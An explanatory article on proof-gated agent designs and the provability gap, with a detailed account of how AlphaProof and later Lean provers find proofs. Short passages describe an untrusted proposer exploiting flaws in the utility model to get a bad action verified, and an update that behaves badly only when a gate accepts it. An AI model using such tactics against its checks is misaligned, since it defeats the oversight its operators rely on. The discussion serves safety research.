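# Machine-learning theorem provers as evidence about the provability gap

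## Agents that may act only on proof

A formal proof is an argument in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Some proposals for safe AI require such a proof before an agent may act. A powerful component that nobody fully trusts suggests an action, and a simple, trusted component checks a proof that the action is at least as good as some safe default. If no valid proof arrives, the agent takes the default. Bad suggestions then do little harm, but the agent also passes up every good action that it cannot prove good, and this loss is called the provability gap.

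When researchers worked out this design in 2013 and 2014, they could only guess at the size of the gap. Since 2024, machine-learning systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof have proved hard mathematical statements in a form that a computer can check. Their successes and failures are evidence about the gap. The evidence is indirect because a theorem about prime numbers differs from a claim about what will happen if an agent acts.

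### The suggester-verifier architecture

The design takes its name from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, a 2014 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They described an agent that makes a single observation *o* and then chooses a single action *a*, each from a finite set. The action includes anything the agent does to itself, so replacing its own source code counts as an action just as moving a robot's arm does.

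A function EU gives the expected utility of each action after each observation. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability and expressed as a number between 0 and 1. EU includes nearly everything the agent assumes about its environment. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory that is precise enough to prove theorems about. It never has to calculate EU's values, which may be infeasible to compute.

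The agent also has a fallback policy, an ordinary program that names a default action, the fallback action, for every observation. Alongside it runs the proposer (Fallenstein and Soares's word is "suggester"), a cleverer program that tries to improve on the default. After each observation the proposer returns either an error or an action *a* together with a formal proof of this sentence:

EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, fallback)

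The proof must be in a fixed formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference. One candidate is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The sentence to be proved is called the target theorem, a term Fallenstein and Soares took from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself. The agent checks the proof and takes action *a* if it is valid. If the proof is invalid, or the proposer returned an error, the agent takes the fallback action.

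The agent either takes the fallback action, and does exactly as well as the fallback, or takes some other action *a* that T proves is at least as good. So anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true should also believe that the agent does at least as well as its fallback, in expectation and as measured by EU. This holds even if the proposer is dishonest or incompetent.

The target theorem uses a weak inequality, so an action passes even if it only ties with the fallback. The fallback itself therefore passes, and an agent with no proofs can still act, though it never improves on its default. Fallenstein and Soares suggested "do nothing" as a first default, because it is "at least unlikely to destroy the world". They borrowed a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback and the proof check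 are meant to keep the agent from being destructive, while whether it is beneficial depends on the proposer.

Neither of them meant this as a design for a real system. In the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein called an agent that acts only on proof a toy model and said that no realistic AI would literally prove its actions good, because any practical system is uncertain about too much. The abstract in MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by the same two researchers, has the same caveat but defends proof-based agents as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. They said they used logic because it is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions, though a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment.

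Still, engineers have since built systems much like the toy. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes one in which an AI agent's call to an outside tool runs only if the agent attaches a proof. The proof has to cover every outcome that the model of the tool allows. The idea goes back to George Necula's proof-carrying code of 1997, and it works because checking a proof is easier than finding one. A checker can follow a finished proof step by step, without having to discover the argument or decide in general which claims are true. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a language model proposes actions and a small deterministic program controls their side effects. Each action has a precondition and a postcondition, and the program blocks a sequence of actions at the first step that fails.

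Both systems require less than Fallenstein and Soares did. They require a proof that an action follows a rule, whereas a target theorem compares the action's whole expected value with that of the default.

### Lean, its kernel and its library

Many of the theorem provers of recent years write their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. A user states a theorem in Lean and then usually proves it with tactics. A tactic is a command that performs one step of the proof and leaves zero or more goals still to prove. Here is a three-line proof, adapted from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial:

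```
example (a b c d : Nat) (hab : a = b) (hbc : b = c) (hcd : c = d) : a = d := by
  apply Eq.trans hab
  apply Eq.trans hbc
  assumption
```

The top line is the statement. It introduces four natural numbers and three assumptions, named `hab`, `hbc` and `hcd`, and the claim that *a* = *d* comes after the last colon. The first line of the proof combines the assumption *a* = *b* with the fact that equality is transitive. It is now enough to show that *b* = *d*, so this becomes the new goal. The next line does the same with *b* = *c* and leaves the goal *c* = *d*. The tactic `assumption` then searches the assumptions for a match and finds `hcd`, so no goals remain.

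Tactics are instructions for building a proof term, a single expression that in this case amounts to `Eq.trans hab (Eq.trans hbc hcd)`. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks that term against the rules of the logic. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger soundness. If the tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it.

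*What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's inner workings, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on this property, called the de Bruijn criterion. To believe a proof, one can ignore how it was found and rely on the checker alone. Lean's kernel is also small enough that outsiders can write their own version and use it to recheck exported proofs. The guide describes this as more than an afternoon's work but within reach of a keen amateur.

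The suggester-verifier architecture needs this division of labour. A neural network can produce tactics by what amounts to educated guessing, and nobody has to trust its guesses as long as the kernel checks the resulting proof. The proof above also hints at how an agent could prove a target theorem without calculating any expected utilities. Suppose it can show that the fallback's expected utility is at most some number *c*, and that the expected utility of action *a* is at least *c*. Then, by transitivity, this time of ≤, the expected utility of *a* is at least that of the fallback.

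Most interesting proofs build on earlier results. Lean's users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, of definitions and proved theorems that any new proof can cite. *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mathlib contained 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors, across algebra, topology, analysis, geometry, number theory, category theory and combinatorics. The formalization described in that paper could start from other people's Lean versions of the p-adic numbers and of standard theorems about them. Someone who wants to prove a theorem about a power grid or a payroll system will probably have to write many of the definitions first.

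### What the gap is, and what an action needs to get through

An action is good if its expected utility is actually at least that of the fallback action. The provability gap is the difference between the good actions available to an agent and those for which it can meet the proof requirement. The gap can be measured by the number of actions lost or by the value lost with them.

The share of better actions an agent loses can differ from the share of value it loses. Suppose the fallback action is worth 0.5 and four better actions are worth 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the agent can prove its case only for the actions worth 0.6 and 0.8, it loses half of the better actions but only 0.1 in value, because it can still take the action worth 0.8 instead of the one worth 0.9. If it can prove its case only for the action worth 0.6, it loses 0.3 in value.

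A good action gets through only if five things hold:

1. Statement: someone can express the claim that the action is at least as good as the fallback in a formal language, and the formal version means what its author intended.
2. Provability: the formal claim follows from the axioms of the chosen theory T.
3. Search: the proposer finds a proof within its budget of time and computing power.
4. Checking: the checker accepts that proof.
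5. Modelling: the formal model behind the claim matches the world.

A better prover most directly improves the search for proofs. Researchers measure this search ability as a proof rate, the share of a stated set of claims for which a system produces an accepted proof within a stated budget. A better prover can also make checking easier by writing proofs that are shorter or that avoid whatever the checker handles badly, but it doesn't change what counts as valid.

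The prover cannot change whether a statement is provable. Some truths have no proof in a given theory, and others have only proofs too long to use. The designers can pick a stronger theory, though they must then trust more axioms, and the proposer can pick a different action.

The original architecture fixes the form of the target theorem, which prevents the proposer from substituting an easier claim. The risk lies in how people defined EU. Present-day coding agents have more freedom over the statement they prove. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), which presents a protocol for running such agents on Lean problems, starts from the observation that a successful check establishes correctness only relative to the formal statement and its dependencies. The check does not show that the agent kept the statement its user had in mind.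 Skill at proving theorems does not solve this problem. Skill at translating ordinary language into Lean might, and the same language model may have both, but these are separate abilities, so researchers have to test them separately.

Modelling is the condition furthest from what a prover does. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean theorems to protect the stored memory of language-model agents, says in an appendix that the kernel certifies the formal statements but not that the model corresponds to the system people actually run. Fallenstein described a similar division in the MIRI interview. She expected an AI to use logic for theorems about how its code would behave on ideal hardware, and probabilities for everything beyond that, including reasoning about ordinary objects such as chairs.

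If the model is wrong and EU underrates a good action, the target theorem is false and has no valid proof, so the gap grows. If EU instead overrates a bad action, the agent takes that action on the basis of a valid proof. A stronger prover could make this second failure more likely, since an untrusted proposer with better search is more likely to find the places where EU is wrong. But people often simplify a model just to keep the proofs manageable, and stronger provers would let them simplify less. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the model was to begin with.

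No gate can close the gap completely in general. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats an agent's updates as changes to a program and the gate as a procedure that must always reach a decision. It proves that no such gate can both reject every non-improvement and accept every available improvement. The proof uses candidates whose behaviour depends on the gate's own verdict. For example, an update could work out whether the gate will accept it, then behave badly if so and well if not. Accepting it lets in a bad update, and rejecting it misses a good one. The result also covers randomized gates with a bounded error rate. It no longer holds when the evaluation has a limit and the number of proposals is finite and known, because the gate can then check everything. Since the proof relies on contrived candidates, it doesn't show how large the gap is in ordinary cases.

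Agents that don't require proof can also miss improvements. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) replaces the proof of each update with a statistical certificate, on the grounds that proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. The user sets a limit on the probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement. The framework does not guarantee that improvements will be found, and the paper lists missed improvements as a drawback to weigh against mistaken acceptances and the expense of testing.

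### Steinhardt and Fallenstein on how much the requirement costs

The most direct argument about the size of the gap took place in 2013, in the comments under *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, thought that MIRI was making too much of the limits of formal self-reference. He pointed out that researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about how programs behave, even though no algorithm can settle such questions for every program.

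He gave a concrete case. A program picks its actions with a function called chooseAction and is considering a replacement, chooseAction2. It wants to be sure that from some moment on the new function always yields more utility than the old one would have:

there is an N such that for all *n* > N, utility2(*n*) > utility(*n*)

This is very hard to establish for two arbitrary functions, and Steinhardt suspected that it was undecidable. But the program chooses chooseAction2 itself, and it can choose one that is easy to reason about. For instance, it could divide all possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and draw an arrow from one piece to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The resulting diagram has an arrow for every transition the real program can make, though it may also have arrows that the program never follows. A guarantee that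 holds for every path through the diagram therefore holds for the program too, and a computer can check a finite diagram completely.

More generally, Steinhardt said, one could require every proposed change to come with a proof that it is safe. He granted that this rule would forbid some changes that are safe but have no such proof. He did not think this a serious restriction, because verification methods already handled fairly complex systems well.

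Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work began with exactly this rule, and that the exclusion of safe but unprovable changes had never been the main difficulty. She sketched how to build an undecidable case, using a function that tests whether it meets the criterion and then does the opposite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* used much the same construction thirteen years later. Fallenstein was not pessimistic about such cases, because many programs can verify the condition for an interesting class of cases, for example by searching for a proof in ZFC.

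She worried about one particular change, in which an agent builds a successor that will also act only on proof. The people who build the first AI would not understand the design of its millionth descendant, so they cannot reason about it in detail. They want a general argument that each generation builds only safe successors. The first AI must also be able to use that argument, and Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal theory can prove about its own reliability, is an obstacle to this.

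Steinhardt and Fallenstein were to some extent talking about different quantities. Steinhardt was concerned with how much value an agent loses by acting only on proof. The agent might be unable to prove its case for the great majority of good changes and still lose very little, provided that some provable change is nearly as good as the best of them. He had encouraging examples from verification, but no measurement of how often such substitutes exist. Fallenstein was concerned with a single high-stakes kind of action, building a successor. If the agent can never justify that, easy substitutes elsewhere don't help. Both could be right. Steinhardt wanted concrete examples of the obstacle and said that the examples he knew from his own work were evidence against it. Fallenstein replied that toy models were as concrete as she could get, since she could not write down a real self-improving AI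 to test.

Muehlhauser had raised a more practical doubt in the MIRI interview that August. He said formal verification scales badly, partly because the computations become intractable and partly because it takes people so many hours to write a correct specification, the formal statement of what a system has to do. Fallenstein expected future AIs to be "up to the task". They would not tire of turning mathematical intuitions into long chains of boring lemmas, and their designers might be able to build them so that their intuitions about code translated easily into formal proofs. This forecast is mainly about finding proofs and hardly addresses the difficulty of writing a correct specification.

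## How AlphaProof finds proofs

Fallenstein's forecast that machines would patiently work through long formal proofs had its first big success in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for pre-university mathematicians. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. AlphaProof is modelled on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. In both, a neural network suggests moves, a search tries out the promising ones, and the network then trains on what the search found. In AlphaProof, the moves are Lean tactics, and a win is a proof that Lean accepts.

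Most of these ingredients existed before AlphaProof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the approach back to OpenAI's GPT-f, which wrote proofs in the formal language Metamath. Other researchers brought the approach to Lean, added reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and then, in HyperTree Proof Search, added a tree search like AlphaZero's. AlphaProof did all this on a much larger scale and could also keep learning while working on a single hard problem. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a later prover with a similar search at its core.

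### Lean as a game

A position in this game, called a state, is the list of goals still open, each with the assumptions available for proving it. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, use the example of proving that every natural number is even or odd. At the start, the only goal is the theorem. The tactic `intro n` fixes an arbitrary natural number *n*, and the goal becomes "*n* is even or *n* is odd". The network reads the state and writes a tactic, both as text, so it can write invalid tactics. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new state or an error.

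AlphaProof subtracts one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits a goal, however, only the longest branch counts. Induction, for example, turns one goal into a base case and an induction step, and the prover has to prove both, but AlphaProof counts only the longer of the two proofs. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which describes an open-source prover that follows AlphaProof's design, expresses this rule as a reward equal to minus the depth of the proof tree. Under this rule, a goal that splits into a hundred one-line cases scores the same as one that splits into two, although Lean has to check fifty times as many cases.

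When a prover splits a goal in two, it can work on the halves separately only if they are independent. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ *m* and *m* ≤ 5 for a number *m* that the prover has yet to choose. The same *m* must satisfy both goals, so NanoProof keeps them together until it has fixed *m*. An agent that proved its target theorem through an intermediate number *c* would face the same problem, because a badly chosen *c* makes one of the halves false.

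### The network and its tactics

The network has 3 billion parameters, according to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper. For a given state, it proposes six tactics, each with a probability, and these probabilities are called the policy. It also estimates how many more tactics the proof will need on its longest branch. This estimate is called the value and is expressed as a negative number, so a value of −4 means about four tactics remain.

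A single tactic can complete a large part of a proof. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 whenever a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. The first brings in a theorem from Mathlib, the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means. The second calls `nlinarith`, a conventional program for proving nonlinear inequalities, with that theorem and four facts about cubes as hints. The network chose the theorem and the hints, and older automation did the algebra.

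In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller prover using a method similar to AlphaProof's and found that reinforcement learning led it to write proofs with fewer, longer tactics. On problems it could solve both before and after this training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2. The median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean took more than three times as long to run it. The number of tactics is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a proof needs.

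### A small search worked by hand

The search builds a tree of states, with the theorem at the root. In each round, called a simulation, it moves down the tree to an unexplored state. The network proposes tactics for that state and estimates its value. Lean runs the tactics immediately, and the search discards those that fail and passes the value estimate back up the path to the root.

At each state on the way down, the search has to choose between the tactics it already knows. Wang and colleagues give explicit formulas for their version, which may differ from AlphaProof's in detail. The search takes the tactic with the highest score:

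score = γ^(*s* − 1) + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *s* is the estimated number of steps to a proof by this route, counting the tactic itself. Since γ is a little below 1, the first term is larger for shorter routes. It is zero for an untried tactic. *P* is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, *N* is the number of visits to the state so far, and *n* is the number of those visits that used this tactic. The second term favours tactics that have a high probability and that the search has rarely used. The factor *c* sets the weight of the second term.

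Suppose the theorem is that *n*² + *n* is even for every natural number *n*, and only two of the proposed tactics run without an error: induction on *n*, with probability 0.6, and rewriting *n*² + *n* as *n*(*n* + 1), with probability 0.4. This example uses γ = 0.8 and *c* = 1 to keep the numbers simple, though real systems set γ much closer to 1.

On the first visit, the network gives the theorem a value of −4. Neither tactic has been tried yet, so on the second visit the search chooses by probability and tries induction. This produces two goals, a base case with a value of −1 and an induction step with a value of −4. (For simplicity, this example evaluates both on the same visit.) The proof needs both goals, so the pair takes the value of the harder one, −4. Applying induction adds one step, so the search passes −5 back to the theorem.

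On the third visit, induction still has the higher score. The search tries a tactic on the induction step because that is the harder goal. The resulting goal looks bad, with a value of −6, or −7 after counting the tactic as a step. The average of −7 and the earlier −4 is −5.5, which becomes the new value of the induction step and therefore of the pair. The theorem's value becomes −6.5.

That is enough to make the search try rewriting on the fourth visit. The new goal, that *n*(*n* + 1) is even, gets a value of −1, so the search passes −2 back to the theorem. On the fifth visit the search follows the same route, and the network suggests citing a Mathlib theorem that covers exactly this goal, which leaves nothing to prove. The search can then abandon induction and stop, because only one of the alternative tactics has to work, whereas a split requires a proof of every goal.

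| Visit | Score of induction | Score of rewriting | What the search does | Value sent back to the theorem | Average value of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | evaluates the theorem | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | tries induction | −5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.57 | works on the induction step | −6.5 | −5.17 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.69 | tries rewriting | −2 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.20 | finishes the proof | – | – |

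The finished proof, in Lean, is:

```
example (n : Nat) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  rw [show n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) by ring]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The network ranked the wrong tactic above the right one here, and a few visits corrected the error. Finding a proof is harder if the right tactic is missing from the first batch of suggestions. The search can get another batch from the network, but Wang and colleagues allow this only while the number of batches so far is at most *C* × *N*^α, where *N* again counts visits to the state. Hubert and colleagues list *C* = 0.01 and α = 0.6 for AlphaProof. If AlphaProof applies the rule in the same form, a state would need about 2,150 visits before it gets a second batch, so nearly all the effort would go into following up the first batch.

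This may be why extra search soon stops helping much. Wang and colleagues gave their prover 32 attempts at each of the 244 competition-style problems in the miniF2F benchmark's test set. It solved 188 problems with 512 simulations per attempt and 195 with sixteen times as many simulations. It still solved 193 when they set all the value estimates to zero. Reinforcement learning made a much larger difference, raising the share of problems solved from 62.3% to 79.9%. These results come from a network about half the size of AlphaProof's, tested on fairly easy problems, so they are only weak evidence about AlphaProof.

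### Training on 80 million statements

AlphaProof's network was first pretrained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It then trained briefly on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a state with the tactic that a human author used next. After this supervised phase, it could imitate the ordinary steps of human proofs. Chen and Jiang regard the reinforcement learning that followed as the crucial stage.

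For that stage AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language. It started from about one million problems and, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of the paper, produced 80 million formal statements. Kripner and Straka cite a figure of 100,000 TPU-days for the translation, where a TPU-day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips. The reinforcement learning took another 80,000 TPU-days.

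A program called the matchmaker picks a statement, and AlphaProof tries either to prove it or to disprove it by proving its negation. The supplement gives a disproof rate of 50%. Every success adds to a store of up to 60 million pairs of states and tactics, and the network trains on samples from it. As the network's tactics improve, the search can find proofs it could not find before, and these become new training data.

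The matchmaker favors statements that AlphaProof proves on some attempts but not others, giving them a weight of 1. It lowers the weight to 0.1 if the first eight attempts all fail and to 0.001 after twelve proofs in a row, and it removes disproved statements. The search budget for each statement starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% with each failure, reaching its limit of 16,000 after 27 failures.

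Many of Gemini's translations must have been wrong, but this matters much less for training than one might expect. As Chen and Jiang point out, a faulty translation that Lean can read is still a definite mathematical statement. Suppose the original problem is to show that *n*² > *n* for every natural number *n* greater than 1, and the translation leaves out the condition. The formal statement is false, because 1² is not greater than 1. AlphaProof can disprove it with that counterexample, and the disproof is sound training data because Lean checks it against the statement as written. Other mistakes make a statement trivially true, so AlphaProof soon proves it twelve times in a row and then rarely sees it again. Some mistakes presumably produce statements that are too hard to prove or disprove, which wastes computing time.

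An agent can't use a proof of some other statement in place of its target theorem, because it needs to know about one particular action.

### Learning during the test

If the network never suggests the tactic that a problem needs, searching longer is a slow way to find a proof. AlphaProof can instead retrain the network on that problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning.

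A language model first writes many variants of the problem. Some are special cases or remove a difficulty, some are more general, some move the problem to a different mathematical structure, and some slightly change an assumption. AlphaProof then runs its training loop again from the fully trained network, using only the original problem and its variants. At first it may prove only the easiest variants. Training on those proofs shifts the network towards tactics that suit this kind of problem, so it can then prove harder variants and, with luck, the original. Chen and Jiang compare this to a mathematician who tries special cases before the general problem.

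Hubert and colleagues put the number of variants in the millions. They report results for two compute budgets, 50 and 500 TPU-days per problem. The larger is equivalent to running 250 chips for two days, and at that budget 160 problems use as much computation as all of AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* mentions an extension of the open system Kimina-Prover that also uses this method.

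### The 2024 Olympiad

The Olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points, and contestants work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem. One of these was Problem 6, the hardest of the year, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combines a language model with a symbolic geometry engine, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

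Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. They took much longer than the contestants. They solved one problem within minutes, but others took up to three days, during which AlphaProof trained on variants of the contest problems.

People translated all six problems into formal language by hand. Four of them were problems such as "find all functions with this property", which have no theorem to prove until someone supplies the answer. According to the paper, as quoted in the forum thread opened by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code and had some hand-written examples, produced hundreds of candidate answers and found the right one for each of the four problems.

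Problem 5, one of the two combinatorics problems, was among those four. So AlphaProof had a formal statement containing the right answer to work on, but failed to prove it. An agent in that position would take the fallback even though a good action was available.

### Benchmark results and limits

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on past problems from the IMO and from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. A table in their supplement breaks the results down by subject and by the amount of computation used on each problem. AlphaProof used only tree search at the two smaller compute budgets and added test-time reinforcement learning at the two larger ones.

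| Computation per problem | IMO algebra | IMO combinatorics | IMO number theory | Putnam algebra | Putnam analysis | Putnam linear algebra | Putnam number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 16.7% | 39.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% | 48.7% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 57.6% |
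| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% | 61.5% | 64.3% | 38.9% | 66.7% |

The top and bottom rows differ in computation by a factor of 360,000. The increase nearly doubled the proof rate in IMO number theory, but in IMO combinatorics it added nine percentage points and left four in five problems unsolved. The clearest evidence of what test-time learning can add is in Putnam linear algebra, where going from two TPU-minutes of search to twelve TPU-hours made almost no difference, but going to 50 TPU-days with learning switched on raised the rate by 11 points. Because that last step also used a hundred times the computation, it doesn't cleanly compare learning with search.

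These rates were far above those of earlier systems. ABEL, a 2024 prover that also used a learned tree search, solved 8 of 660 Putnam problems (about 1%) in Wang and colleagues' comparison. AlphaProof's test set was different, but even with two TPU-minutes per problem, its solve rate was many times higher in each of the four Putnam subjects in the table. Much of the advantage may come from scale. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof's reinforcement learning alone used more than two thousand times as much computation as ABEL's entire training.

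Scale is also one of the limits that Chen and Jiang discuss, since few university groups could afford to train such a system or even run it on a hard problem. Another limit is subject matter, because competition problems use concepts that Mathlib already contains, while research often needs new definitions before anyone can state a theorem. Even for competition problems, Mathlib had too little plane geometry, which is why DeepMind needed AlphaGeometry 2 at the Olympiad. Later provers, many of them large language models that write out whole proofs, have since surpassed all these results.

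### What such a prover could do for an agent

AlphaProof found proofs that earlier automation could not, so a prover like it would shrink the part of an agent's provability gap that comes from failed searches. How much it shrinks depends on how long the agent can wait. In IMO number theory, AlphaProof proved about half as many statements with two TPU-minutes per statement as with 500 TPU-days. An agent that had to decide on comparably hard claims within minutes, with only a few chips, would take the fallback in many cases where a longer search would have found a proof. Two or three days of computation might be reasonable for a decision with lasting effects, such as a change to the agent's own code.

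The benchmarks are harder than an agent's situation in one way, because AlphaProof had to prove the statement it was given, whereas an agent that fails to justify one action can try a similar one. Training on disproofs would help the agent move on sooner. If the prover shows that an action is worse than the fallback according to the agent's model, the agent can drop it immediately and spend the remaining time on another.

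An agent's task would be harder than AlphaProof's in other ways. AlphaProof learned from 300,000 human proof steps and 80 million statements in a field where the definitions were already in place. Nobody has a comparable stock of formal claims about the consequences of actions. Test-time learning would also need variants of the agent's problem, such as the same decision with fewer possible outcomes or over a shorter period. These seem easy enough to generate, but they help only if the proofs for the simple cases resemble the proof for the real decision.

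The proofs would probably explain little to the agent's operators. AlphaProof's solution to a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral unnecessarily handles the case in which there are no real numbers. Kripner and Straka found that their prover also padded its proofs, and an automatic clean-up cut one from 30 tactics to three. Padding doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof, but a change in the software can. In the forum thread, a reader copied one of AlphaProof's published proofs into a newer version of Lean and got an error because one of the tactics had changed. Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, directed him to the version that the paper had used. An agent would have to keep its prover and its checker on the same version of Lean and Mathlib, or it could lose good actions because of an update.

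## Open provers and general models working with Lean

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time, and Lean checks each tactic before the search moves on. In most later provers, a language model writes the entire proof and Lean then checks it. The early ones were specialized models that research groups trained on Lean proofs, and the groups published the weights so that anyone could run them. By late 2026, general-purpose models that use Lean as a tool had overtaken these specialized provers. One general-purpose model proved nearly all of a collection of 672 Putnam competition problems, at an average cost of 17 cents.

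### Writing the whole proof

In the basic loop, the model reads a formal statement and writes a complete proof, which Lean checks. If Lean finds an error, the program discards the proof and the model starts again from scratch. Researchers report the proof rate as pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds.

Kimina-Prover, a 2025 model from the research group Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reasons at length before it settles on a proof. According to HKUST's *Kimina-Prover*, a talk abstract, it uses no tree search, value estimates or feedback from Lean. Slides hosted by the mathematics institute ICERM (2025) describe the training. The model first imitated about 20,000 examples that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written in the reasoning format, then learned by reinforcement from its own attempts. The developers filtered out attempts whose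 reasoning contained no blocks of Lean tactics or did not cover the final proof, because otherwise the format tended to collapse. On miniF2F, the trained model solved 52.94% of the problems with one attempt each and 80.74% with 8,192 attempts each.

Whole-proof models need far fewer samples than tree search. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) compares several provers with 7 billion parameters on the same benchmark. BFS-Prover, which uses tree search, solved 70.83% of the problems with a budget of about 2.5 million model calls per problem (2,048 × 2 × 600). A small version of Kimina-Prover solved 70.8% with 1,024 whole proofs per problem. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in samples, because a tactic may be only a few words long, while a proof with its reasoning may run to thousands.

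### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

One mistake invalidates a whole proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about 11% of the time, and there is a 43% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If the model could try each step separately, up to five times, it would finish all ten steps more than 99% of the time and write no more text than in five complete attempts. This assumes that somebody has already found the right ten steps.

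Ren and colleagues used this idea to produce training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, works out a proof in ordinary language and divides it into smaller claims.
2. It writes each claim in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go.
3. A much smaller prover tries to prove each claim, using the earlier claims as assumptions.
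4. If it proves them all, a program replaces the placeholders with the proofs, which completes the proof of the original theorem.

For the theorem that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive natural numbers, the sketch after step 2 might be:

```
example (n : Nat) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
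  omega
```

The last line calls `omega`, a conventional program for linear arithmetic, which derives divisibility by 6 from the two claims. The small prover only has to prove `h2` and `h3`.

Ren and colleagues kept the problems that the small prover could not solve whole but could solve in pieces. This gave them hundreds of proofs, and they joined each one to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about how to divide the problem. They trained the large model on these examples and then with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. Its proofs often departed from the plan in its reasoning, so early in training they also penalised proofs that left out planned claims. They report that this made the model more accurate, especially on theorems that need many steps.

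The finished model produces its plan and proof in a single output. It solved 88.9% of miniF2F with 8,192 attempts per problem, but only 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench, a much harder set of formalised Putnam problems.

### Repairing a proof from Lean's errors

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is not given Lean's reasons for rejecting a proof. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. When a proof fails, the model takes the failed proof, its own earlier reasoning and the errors as input, and writes a corrected version. In the standard setting, it can do this twice before it has to start over.

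With 32 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 43 PutnamBench problems without repairs and 57 with them. The token limit for an attempt including repairs was only a third higher than for a single proof. On miniF2F, 32 attempts with up to five repairs each solved 92.7% of the problems, slightly more than 8,192 attempts without repairs. When Lin and colleagues withheld the error messages and told the model only that its proof had failed, it solved significantly fewer problems.

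They also turned failures into training data. A failed proof often contains a sensible subgoal that the model couldn't prove, and Lean can extract it as a separate, easier theorem. Since the subgoal may be false, they added its negation to the training set as well. Long training improved the model's first attempt but made its attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of making 32 attempts instead of one. Averaging the trained weights with those of the original model restored some of the variety.

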